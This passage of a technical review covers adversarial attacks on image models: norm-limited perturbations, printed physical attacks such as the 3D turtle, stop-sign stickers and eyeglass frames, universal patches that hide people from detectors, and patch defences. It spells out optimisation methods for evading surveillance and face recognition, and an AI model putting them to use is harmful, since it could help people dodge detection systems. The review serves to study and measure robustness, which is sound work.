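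Training against larger changes in one norm can also make a model less robust to other attacks. In the original version of their paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and scored them relative to models specialized for each attack, much as MultiRobustBench does. When they raised the L∞ training limit from 8 to 32 brightness levels, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but the average score on six other attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8, still above an undefended network's 14.0. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation of training on L2 alone, but raised the best score on the other attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

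Varying the training pictures in other ways may help more. On the CIFAR-10 version of the test, Kaufmann and colleagues combined L∞ training at 8/255 with PixMix, which modifies training pictures without computing attacks. Average accuracy on the unseen effects rose from 41.4% to 47.4%, and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%.

### Small changes that alter what a picture shows

A norm limit can also allow changes that turn a picture into something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such changes in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A classifier that counts as robust within the limit must keep the picture's original label, so it misclassifies the changed picture.

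The researchers used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, the only image task on which networks could withstand large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted the training digits of other classes and found the one closest to the test digit. It then used that digit to alter the test digit within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change succeeded if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

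With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at the 0.4 limit. It gave 96% of the program's digits their original label, but its labels matched the people's on only 63% of those digits and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it assumes that the right label never changes. Robust training also reduced agreement with the people. Among the program's digits that changed people's answers at the 0.3 limit, an undefended network matched the people's labels on 33%, while a network trained to resist changes of that size matched them on none.

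A limit of 0.4 is almost 13 times the usual 8/255, so we can't tell from the digits whether the CIFAR-10 limit is too wide. To examine that limit directly, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which AutoAttack had succeeded against one of their networks, and asked three people and GPT-4 to label the attacked versions. On average the people labeled about 64% correctly, and GPT-4 44%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions of the same pictures, so the attack caused many of their errors.

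The team called an attacked picture valid if two of the four labellers identified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network still fails on 1,902 pictures that the labellers could read, so the loose limit explains only about a quarter of its failures. The count is rough because all three labellers belonged to the research team. Their estimate that people would score about 90% on all the attacked pictures also assumes that people would get the 7,371 pictures the network classified correctly right too.

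The problem may grow as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which attacks computed on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks computed on ordinary ones.

It also affects MultiRobustBench, whose strongest L∞ attack changes pixel values by up to 0.1, or 25.5 brightness levels. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Some of the benchmark's hardest settings therefore probably include pictures to which no classifier should still give the original label. Scoring against specialists partly corrects for this, because the specialists face the same limits.

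### The case for and against norm limits

Norm limits can be useful even if attackers ignore them. A limit such as 8/255 is exact, so different teams can test their networks under the same rules, and a verifier has a definite set of images to check. Robustness within the limit is also a minimum requirement, since an attacker who can make any change can make small ones. In the 2026 version of their paper, retitled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues call this robustness necessary but not sufficient, and say that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues give a reason unrelated to security. Machines now outperform people on some tasks, yet small changes can reduce them to guessing, so robustness measures a kind of progress that clean accuracy misses.

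In the critics' best-known paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a set of rules in the name of security should give at least one convincing example of a situation it fits, preferably a real one. Kang and colleagues cite the paper for a stronger claim, that real attackers are not bound by norm limits on how much they change an image. They point to online advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers. These advertisers want people to see the advert, but have no reason to care whether a pixel changed by 8 levels or 80.

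The critics seem right about security. A company that wants to know whether its filter will withstand attacks learns little from an L∞ score, because those scores poorly predicted results on ImageNet-UA. But that doesn't refute the claim that the limit is a useful minimum. The misread pictures are a stronger objection to that claim. At a limit of 8/255 this objection applies to a minority of failures, but at 0.4 on handwritten digits, high robust accuracy can itself be a fault.

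Replacing the norms with a better distance is hard. Tramèr and colleagues considered a distance that always puts pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things. Anyone who had one could label new pictures without error by comparing each with one labelled example per class and choosing the nearest. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. LPIPS is a rough substitute that relies on a trained network, which may have weaknesses of its own.

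A list of attacks has a different drawback, which is that it is never complete. Adding an attack to MultiRobustBench can lower a network's worst-case score but not raise it, and a network that resists all eight effects in ImageNet-UA may still fail on an effect that isn't included.

Rando and colleagues describe the problems that arise when any text counts as a permitted input, as it usually does when researchers test language models. There is often no exact test of whether an attack has worked, so researchers use another model to judge, and that model can be wrong or open to attack itself. Automated searches also find weaker attacks than human experts do, which makes it hard to tell a strong defence from a poorly tested one. With image classifiers, researchers can at least check the output against a correct label, even when the permitted changes are hard to define.

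## The stickered stop sign and the printed turtle

In the tests described so far, the attacker edited an image file. Between 2016 and 2018, several teams tested whether adversarial examples still work after being printed and photographed. Their methods remain in use. *VIPA* (2026), a study of attacks that use light projectors, cites the methods behind the turtle and the stop sign as ways to keep an attack effective when a camera captures it.

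### What changes between the file and the network

A computed pattern passes through several stages before it reaches the network, and each can alter it:

- The printer cannot produce every colour that a screen can, and gets others slightly wrong.
- The viewpoint determines how many pixels the object covers and how much the angle distorts it.
- The lighting brightens, darkens or tints the pattern.
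- Poor focus or motion blurs it. If an attacker raises one value by 8 levels and lowers its neighbour by 8, a blur that averages the two leaves no change at all.
- The camera's sensor adds noise, and its software adjusts the colours and usually compresses the file.
- The recognition program resizes the photograph to fit the network, which mixes neighbouring pixels again.

Small changes are the most easily lost in printing. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled face-recognition networks by editing image files, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel across the face. When they printed and scanned a pattern, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the change used in the attack.

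### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how many adversarial examples still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, when the attacker does nothing to prepare them for it. They printed ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, indoors and from roughly straight ahead. A program used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and cut out the pictures.

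They compared three attacks. FGSM takes a single step, while the second attack takes many small steps, much as PGD does. The third also takes many steps, but towards the label that the network considered least likely, which might be "aeroplane" for a picture of a dog. The table covers only pictures that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. It gives the share that the network still mislabelled in the photograph, for limits of 2 to 16 brightness levels.

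| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 38.9% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Many steps | 28.3% | 47.6% | 47.9% | 59.6% |
| Many steps, least likely label | 17.9% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 27.8% |

The attack that reduced accuracy most on the image files had the least effect after the images were printed and photographed. At ε = 16, the least-likely-label attack reduced accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs, compared with 71.1% for photographs of unaltered pictures. FGSM remained almost as effective after printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks rely on finely matched pixel values, which printing and photography easily disturb.

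This could also explain why survival at ε = 16 rose to 94.9% for FGSM but fell to 12.5% for the least-likely-label attack when the researchers kept only pictures on which the digital attack had succeeded with high confidence. High confidence on the image file therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will work once the image is printed.

The researchers also applied some of the distortions separately, by computer. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and the ordinary many-step attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80% to 90% of those from the many-step attacks.

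Each experiment used about 100 pictures. Some of the errors came from the photography, since accuracy on unaltered pictures usually fell by several points too. The main limitation is that the camera always faced the page, whereas a car approaches a sign from a distance and often at an angle.

### The moving-camera objection

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this movement would defeat the attack. To attack YOLO, a detector (a program that finds and labels objects in a scene), they printed altered stop signs on ordinary office paper and photographed them from two distances. With a many-step attack, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs at half a metre, compared with 65% of unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

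The team then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the others. A car that took a majority vote over successive frames would therefore usually identify the sign correctly.

The paper test is weaker evidence than it looks, because at 1.5 metres YOLO already missed most of the unaltered signs. Some attacks also grew stronger with distance. The FGSM patterns computed against a separate sign classifier were coarser than those computed against YOLO. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found only 7% of the signs with the coarser patterns, compared with 30% of unaltered signs, though there were only 30 of each.

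The more important limitation is that the test used only attacks computed for a single view. Lu and colleagues recognised this and left open whether an example could work from most distances and angles.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that a network labelled it "desktop computer", and enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the right label. But he produced other pictures that fooled the network at many sizes and angles, by including those variations in the computation.

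Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named the method expectation over transformation (EOT). An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered picture x′, close to the original x, that maximises

log P(target label | x′)

The network, however, receives t(x′), where t stands for everything that happens to the picture on the way, such as rotation, dimming and noise. The attacker can't know t in advance but can choose a range of likely transformations and maximise the average over them:

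average over t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · distance between t(x′) and t(x) ]

The second term keeps the altered object looking like the original, and λ sets its weight. The distance uses a colour space in which equal steps look roughly equal to people.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attack needs only a small addition to PGD. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of random transformations, computes the gradient through each one back to the printed pattern, and moves the pattern in the average direction. The logarithm helps because it gives most weight to views in which the target label is still very unlikely. The same technique broke several randomised defences in 2018 by averaging over their random numbers.

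A small example shows why optimising for one view fails. Suppose an attacker can change two dots on a stop sign by amounts d₁ and d₂, each between −1 and 1. The margin of the label "stop sign" is

near view: 2 − d₁ − 4d₂

far view: 2 + 2d₁ − 3d₂

The first dot has opposite effects in the two views because it falls on different pixels, whose weights have opposite signs. An attacker who considers only the near view sets both dots to 1. The near margin drops to −3, but the far margin is +1, so the network classifies the sign correctly from a distance.

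The average of the two margins is 2 + 0.5d₁ − 3.5d₂, which is lowest at d₁ = −1 and d₂ = 1. The near margin is then −1 and the far margin −3, so the attack works in both views.

Fooling both views requires larger changes than fooling one. If each dot could change by only 0.5, the attacker could still fool the near view alone, with a margin of −0.5, but no choice of d₁ and d₂ would fool both. Athalye and colleagues also found in their experiments that a wider range of views usually requires a larger change. If the range is too wide, no pattern works.

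### The turtle and the baseball

To attack a solid object, the team altered its texture, the colour pattern on its surface. For any pose, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to the texture is easy to compute. The simulated views included every rotation. For the printed objects, the team also varied the light from half to double strength and allowed for camera noise and printing errors of up to 30% in each colour.

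They then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. The target labels, chosen at random, were "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. The table compares the results with those for simulated views.

| Test | Target label | Other wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures, simulated views | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
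| 200 textured objects, simulated views | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

The turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, although the researchers' own announcement, labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), says this happened "at every viewpoint". The result is still strong evidence that an attack can keep working when the angle and light change. It is much weaker evidence about distance, because the farthest simulated camera position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. Lu and colleagues had compared distances that differed by a factor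 of three.

Modelling the distortions also helps when the changes are too small to notice. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the 2016 printing test with the changes limited to between 2 and 16 brightness levels. Ordinary FGSM and PGD changes did not survive printing. Attacks that computed the loss from the network's predictions on the printed and photographed images often reduced accuracy to zero.

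### Eyeglass frames

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues had already optimised a single pattern to work across a few dozen real photographs of an attacker, rather than simulated views. They printed the pattern on the frames of the attacker's glasses, which covered about 6% of the face image. In the optimisation, they also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras record badly, and colours that the printer couldn't produce.

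Three of the researchers tried the frames on two networks trained to recognise them among celebrities and, in one case, colleagues. They avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs, although one researcher needed larger frames to fool one of the networks. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100%. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs. That fell to 48% when the system accepted a match only above a confidence threshold, as a real access system might.

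The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression. These conditions are closer to those of a door camera than to those of street surveillance. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, treats the frames as the starting point for later physical attacks on face recognition.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, took on the harder conditions of a road. Their attacker wants a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit and can put stickers on the sign, but has no control over the background. The attack looks for the change δ that minimises

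λ · size of (M·δ) + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), target label)

M is a mask, a grid with ones where the stickers go and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it removes every change outside the stickers. To position the stickers, the team first optimised a change over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change in a few places. They then put the stickers on those places and optimised again. They also shaped some masks to look like graffiti, which passers-by tend to ignore.

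NPS, the non-printability score, comes from the eyeglass study. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances from that colour to every colour the printer can produce. If the printer could produce only grey values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a value of 0.5 would score zero, because one distance is zero. A value of 1.0 would score 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. Minimising the score therefore pulls each colour towards a printable one. *AdvScene* (2026) lists the score and the mask among the tools that physical attacks use to keep their patterns printable.

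The last term is the average over views, where J is the loss for the target label and f is the classifier. The images xᵢ are photographs of real signs from different distances and angles, plus copies that the team digitally cropped, brightened or distorted. Tᵢ rotates and shrinks the stickers to match the sign in each image. Real photographs can include effects that a simulation misses, but collecting them takes manual work.

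The team photographed the stickered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed it from a car approaching on a straight road at up to 20 miles per hour, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. An image counted as a success only if the classifier returned the target label and had correctly classified an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

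| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Target label | 15 positions | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

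Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the US classifier gave the sign with black and white stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign.

The team built both classifiers from public collections of sign photographs, rather than taking them from a car, and had full access to their weights. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. With random crops that contained most of the sign, the black and white stickers made the US classifier give a wrong label 90% of the time and the target label 70% of the time. For the German classifier, the figures were 100% and 60%. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), covered in a later section, reports much lower success than expected for academic attacks on commercial systems.

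### From classifiers to detectors

Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the stop-sign team's own photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The group argued that a car needs a detector because its camera records a whole street. Cropping by hand also makes the sign fill the image at any distance, which removes much of the variation that the attack was supposed to survive. A detector has to find the sign itself, and the box it draws is seldom exact.

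The result shows that these stickers were no threat to those two detectors. It is weaker evidence that detectors are harder to fool in general, because the stickers were computed for other networks and may not have transferred. Inexact cropping doesn't fully explain the failure, since the stickers still caused errors on most random crops.

Two months later, three of the four researchers fooled a detector themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, optimised stop-sign patterns against Faster R-CNN, using frames from many videos. They inserted three patterns into video digitally, then printed them and filmed the prints from a car. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector found the sign.

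| Pattern | Inserted by computer | Printed | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with large changes | 5% | 54% | 54% |
| One with extreme changes | 3% | 37% | 74% |

On video, all three patterns hid the sign from the detector almost completely. When printed, the two milder patterns were no better at evading detection than an ordinary sign, and only the extreme one had a clear effect. The ordinary sign was smaller, which probably made it harder to detect, so the comparison may understate the patterns' effect. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by members of the stop-sign team, likewise reports that their original changes were not enough to fool detectors and that they had to extend the method.

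Later studies still find that attacks work less well once printed, or test too few prints to tell. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), patterns along the edges of traffic signs succeeded less often after printing. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a success rate of 12.1% in simulation. Its physical sample was so small that it showed only that the physical success rate was below about 13.3%, which leaves open whether printing weakened the attack.

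*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* questions whether anyone would bother with the sticker attack. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over takes far less skill, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good reason not to treat the sticker attack as a likely crime. But bagging a sign is not quite interchangeable with stickering it, because a bag alerts human drivers, who may ignore stickers that look like graffiti.

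## Printed patches against object detectors

Athalye et al. computed their pattern for one turtle, and Eykholt et al. made stickers that fitted only stop signs. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown et al. (2017) made a sticker that works next to almost any object. A standard ImageNet classifier labelled their photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table too, the classifier returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. An attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance, so one person could compute such a patch and share the file for others to print.

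### Any content, limited area

In a patch attack, the attacker may change one region of the image in any way but must leave the rest alone. The threat model limits the region's area and usually lets the attacker choose its position. An L∞ limit of 8/255 rules out most such changes, so a model's robust accuracy at that limit is weak evidence of how well it withstands patches.

The linear classifier from the first section gives a rough comparison between small changes to a whole image and large changes to part of it. Changing every value by 8/255 shifts the classifier's score as much as changing 6.3% of the values by half the full range. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 6.3% of the values fill a square about 56 pixels wide.

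That calculation assumes a patch fitted to one picture. Brown and colleagues wanted a universal patch, which works on pictures the attacker has never seen. They looked for the patch p that maximises

average over x, l and t of [ log P(target label | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here x is a training picture, l a position, t a rotation and change of size, and A the operation that pastes the patch into the picture. This is expectation over transformation, with the average extended to different scenes and positions. The background changes throughout the optimisation, so the patch can't depend on it.

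Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 pictures, with the patch in random positions. Larger patches succeeded more often, and the patches did far better than a pasted photograph of a real toaster. But a universal patch has to be much larger than a change computed for a single picture. Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's effect to how classifiers learn. Each ImageNet photograph has one correct label even if it shows several things, so the network learns to identify the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real object.

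A detector reports every object separately. Brown and colleagues therefore expected a toaster patch to make a detector report a toaster where the patch lies, without changing what it reports elsewhere in the picture. This would be an appearing attack. A hiding attack, which makes a detector miss a real object, is harder.

### Hiding from every candidate box

The detector YOLOv2 divides a picture into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and considers five candidate boxes in each, which makes 845 boxes for a picture of 416 by 416 pixels. It gives each box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object, and a probability for each class. Several boxes usually cover the same object, so the detector keeps the highest-scoring one and discards those that overlap it.

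Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, explain why this makes detectors hard to fool. Suppose three boxes around a person score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the detector reports anything above 0.4. If a patch lowers only the first score, the detector reports the second box instead. The patch has to suppress all three, so Wu and colleagues minimise a loss that covers every box:

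loss = the sum over boxes of max(s + 1, 0)²

where s is a box's raw score, positive if the detector sees an object. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, and one at −1 or below adds nothing, so the optimisation doesn't waste effort on boxes that the detector already ignores.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, trained a patch to hide people from YOLOv2. They used a simpler loss, the detector's highest score in the picture. Because people vary far more than stop signs do, they trained the patch on photographs of many pedestrians, pasting it over the middle of each person. They also penalised unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes. The table gives recall, the share of people the detector still found.

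| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Trained to lower the "person" probability | 77.58% |
| Trained to lower objectness times "person" probability | 39.31% |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The 100% follows from the test's design, which counted only people YOLOv2 had detected without a patch. All five figures come from digital images. Thys and colleagues also printed the best patch on a card about 40 cm wide and filmed people holding it. It often worked when held in the right place, but they gave no success rate. Their patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, which has a very different design.

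### Shirts

In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured both versions of the attack. Cloth wrinkles as its wearer moves, so they filmed people in shirts with a printed checkerboard and tracked its corners from frame to frame. They applied the distortions they recorded to the adversarial pattern during training. The table gives the share of video frames in which each attack succeeded.

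| Pattern | Detector | Digital | Printed shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with cloth distortions | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| Trained with cloth distortions | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |
| Trained without them | YOLOv2 | 48% | 37% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 24% | 18% |

The detectors reported a person only at a confidence of 0.7 or more, so someone detected at 0.6 counted as hidden. A security system with a lower threshold would probably detect more of the wearers. The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees off centre. At 30 degrees, part of the pattern turned out of view and the success rate fell sharply. The success rate was 32% when the wearer sat down.

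Wu and colleagues also printed patterns on sweatshirts and fooled YOLOv2 about half the time. But in their tests, training with simulated cloth distortions made the patterns less effective. They used random distortions, while Xu and colleagues used measured ones, which may explain why the two results differ.

Any patch hides part of the person, so their control tests with a plain grey patch help in interpreting all such results. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. On one version of Faster R-CNN, the grey patch lowered the score from 82.2 to 50.0, and the most effective computed patch lowered it to 21.5. Covering the person therefore accounted for more than half of the computed patch's effect. On YOLOv2, it accounted for only about 30%.

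Wu and colleagues also investigated why printed patches work less well than digital ones. They put paper patches on printed photographs of people and photographed the result. These patches worked only slightly better than full-size posters, even though the test involved no cloth or real people. The team concluded that the camera causes most of the loss, through coarse pixels, image processing and compression.

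### APRICOT

In all the studies above, the researchers took the photographs themselves and chose the distances and angles. To build *APRICOT*, a collection of 1,011 photographs, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) gave 60 printed patches to 20 volunteers, who photographed them in public places with their phones. The patches were 10 inches across and designed for appearing attacks. Each was meant to make one of three detectors report an object such as an apple or a suitcase.

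The table shows how often each detector reported an object at the patch's location, for patches computed on that same detector. "Target" means the intended object, and "any" includes other wrong answers.

| Detector | Target, digital | Target, photographed | Any, digital | Any, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

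Printing may not explain the whole drop, because the patches also differed in size. They filled 5% to 25% of the digital pictures but typically only about 2% of the photographs. On digital pictures, Faster R-CNN reported the target for 7% of patches that filled less than a tenth of the picture, 64% of those that filled 10% to 20%, and 83% of larger ones. For patches in the smallest group, the rate was higher on photographs, at 15%, and in the eleven photographs with a larger patch, the detector reported the target every time. The volunteers' distance from the patch could therefore explain the whole drop in targeted success for Faster R-CNN. RetinaNet, however, did worse on photographs even within the smallest group, at 1% against 5% on digital pictures.

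The "any" columns probably overstate the attack's effectiveness. Detectors often classified round patches as frisbees or doughnuts and square ones as televisions or books, and they might have done the same with any brightly coloured card.

### REAP

Volunteers' photographs are realistic, but nobody can use them to test a new patch without printing it and starting again. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a test that can render any patch onto 14,651 real traffic signs in street photographs. For each sign it stores two adjustments:

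- The geometric adjustment uses four points on the sign's outline to work out how the sign is tilted, then tilts the patch in the same way.
- The lighting adjustment computes new value = α × patch value + β, with α and β taken from the sign's own dark and bright areas. On a sign in shadow, α might be 0.4 and β 0.1. White in the patch then becomes 0.5 and black becomes 0.1, so the patch loses more than half its contrast.

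The team checked the rendering by photographing 44 signs with and without a real printed patch. Rendered pixel values were typically off by 0.11, or 28 brightness levels, so the match was good but not exact.

The attacker in these tests has the detector's weights and computes one patch for each type of sign. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign or mislabels it. Hingun and colleagues compared REAP with the kind of simulation common in earlier work, which pastes a clean drawing of a sign onto a street scene and rotates it slightly. In the table, a small patch is 10 by 10 inches, and a large one is a pair of 10 by 20 inch rectangles. (DINO, a detector, is unrelated to the DINOv2 network mentioned earlier.)

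| Detector | Small, simple | Small, REAP | Large, simple | Large, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

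The simple simulation overstated attack success in every case. A fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because the sign types easiest to attack in the simulation weren't reliably the easiest in REAP. Lighting mattered more than geometry. Without the lighting adjustment, success rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed. That seems right for small patches, but large ones, about the size used in earlier stop-sign studies, still defeated the undefended detectors more than 80% of the time. They argue that patches this big attract attention. But Brown and colleagues had already argued that people who notice a patch may take it for art, and that many systems run with nobody checking the images.

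The results for adversarial training need more caution. On a version of the test with 100 sign types, the adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of signs with a small one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfit to its training patches. It may have learned that a patch indicates a sign, and a test that puts patches only on signs can't rule this out. Stronger attacks, with a separate patch for every sign, raised the attack success rate on this detector only to 2.7%. The team still calls its conclusion tentative.

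### Defences that look for the patch

A patch strong enough to survive printing tends to be bright and busy, so many defences try to find and remove it. Braunegg and colleagues trained a network to detect patches, and it reached an average precision of 94.3 on the APRICOT photographs. A version trained on squares and circles of random noise reached 93.6, which suggests that both had mainly learned to detect colourful, textured shapes. An attacker could therefore try to evade them with a patch that looks different.

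Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine such defences against 94 patches on 11 detectors, using 94,000 pictures. They also covered two defences with guarantees, a type explained in the next section. The table gives the average precision for detecting people in hiding attacks, both as a mean and for the worst combination of patch and detector. Without a defence, the mean was 30.7. The last column describes the result when the attacker designed the patch to get past the defence.

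| Defence | What it looks for | Average | Worst | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Regions unlike ordinary pictures | 76.5 | 55.8 | Weakened |
| PAD | Regions that don't belong in the scene | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely held |
| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training | 75.9 | 46.9 | Weakened |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 | Weakened |
| SAC | Patches like those in its training | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
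| Jedi | Regions with unusually high disorder | 58.9 | 19.0 | Largely held |
| Zmask | Unusually strong responses inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 | Largely held |

LGS, for example, smooths out image regions with abrupt changes, so an adaptive attacker adds a loss term that penalizes abrupt changes in the patch. The resulting patch is smooth and still fools the detector.

The defences that held up did so for different reasons, not all of them reassuring. Jedi and Zmask detect properties that a patch seems to need, so removing those properties weakens the attack. This hinders attackers, but both defences were among the weakest against ordinary patches. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to a complex model that makes gradients hard to optimise. They give a similar explanation for DIFFender, another of the nine defences, whose image generator uses random numbers. Earlier defences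 with these features often turned out to be masking gradients, and better attacks broke them. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture, and in a test with printed patches it sometimes misidentified people as patches and removed them.

Defences trained on example patches can fail badly on a new kind of patch. With SAC, the defence introduced in *Segment and Complete* (2021), a detector's average precision was only 4.2 against patches made with the method of Wu and colleagues. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection, whose training set contained none of those patches, the score rose to 71.3. A varied training set helps, but it can't include every future patch design.

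Patches disguised as natural images, such as a picture of a dog, are especially hard to remove. SAC made no difference against one such type, and most other defences helped only slightly. But these patches are also less effective as attacks. Without any defence, detectors scored 71 to 73 against the two natural-looking types, compared with 34 to 44 against three ordinary ones.

Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) propose a defence of this kind for image classifiers in *STRAP-ViT*. It finds the parts of a picture whose internal values look statistically unusual and scrambles them with randomly chosen operations. They report that accuracy against patches trained beforehand stays within 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy. They expect the randomness to make adaptive attacks extremely difficult, but attackers got past several earlier randomised defences by averaging over the random numbers.

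### Patches against robots

Patches also work on models that control a robot arm using camera pictures and a written instruction. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, computed a patch on one such model, FastWAM, to make the model's internal values just before the choice of movement differ as much as possible from normal. They placed the patch, a square 25 cm wide, under an object the robot had to handle. The table gives the share of 400 simulated tasks that each model completed.

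| Model | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to compute the patch) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM (not used) | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |

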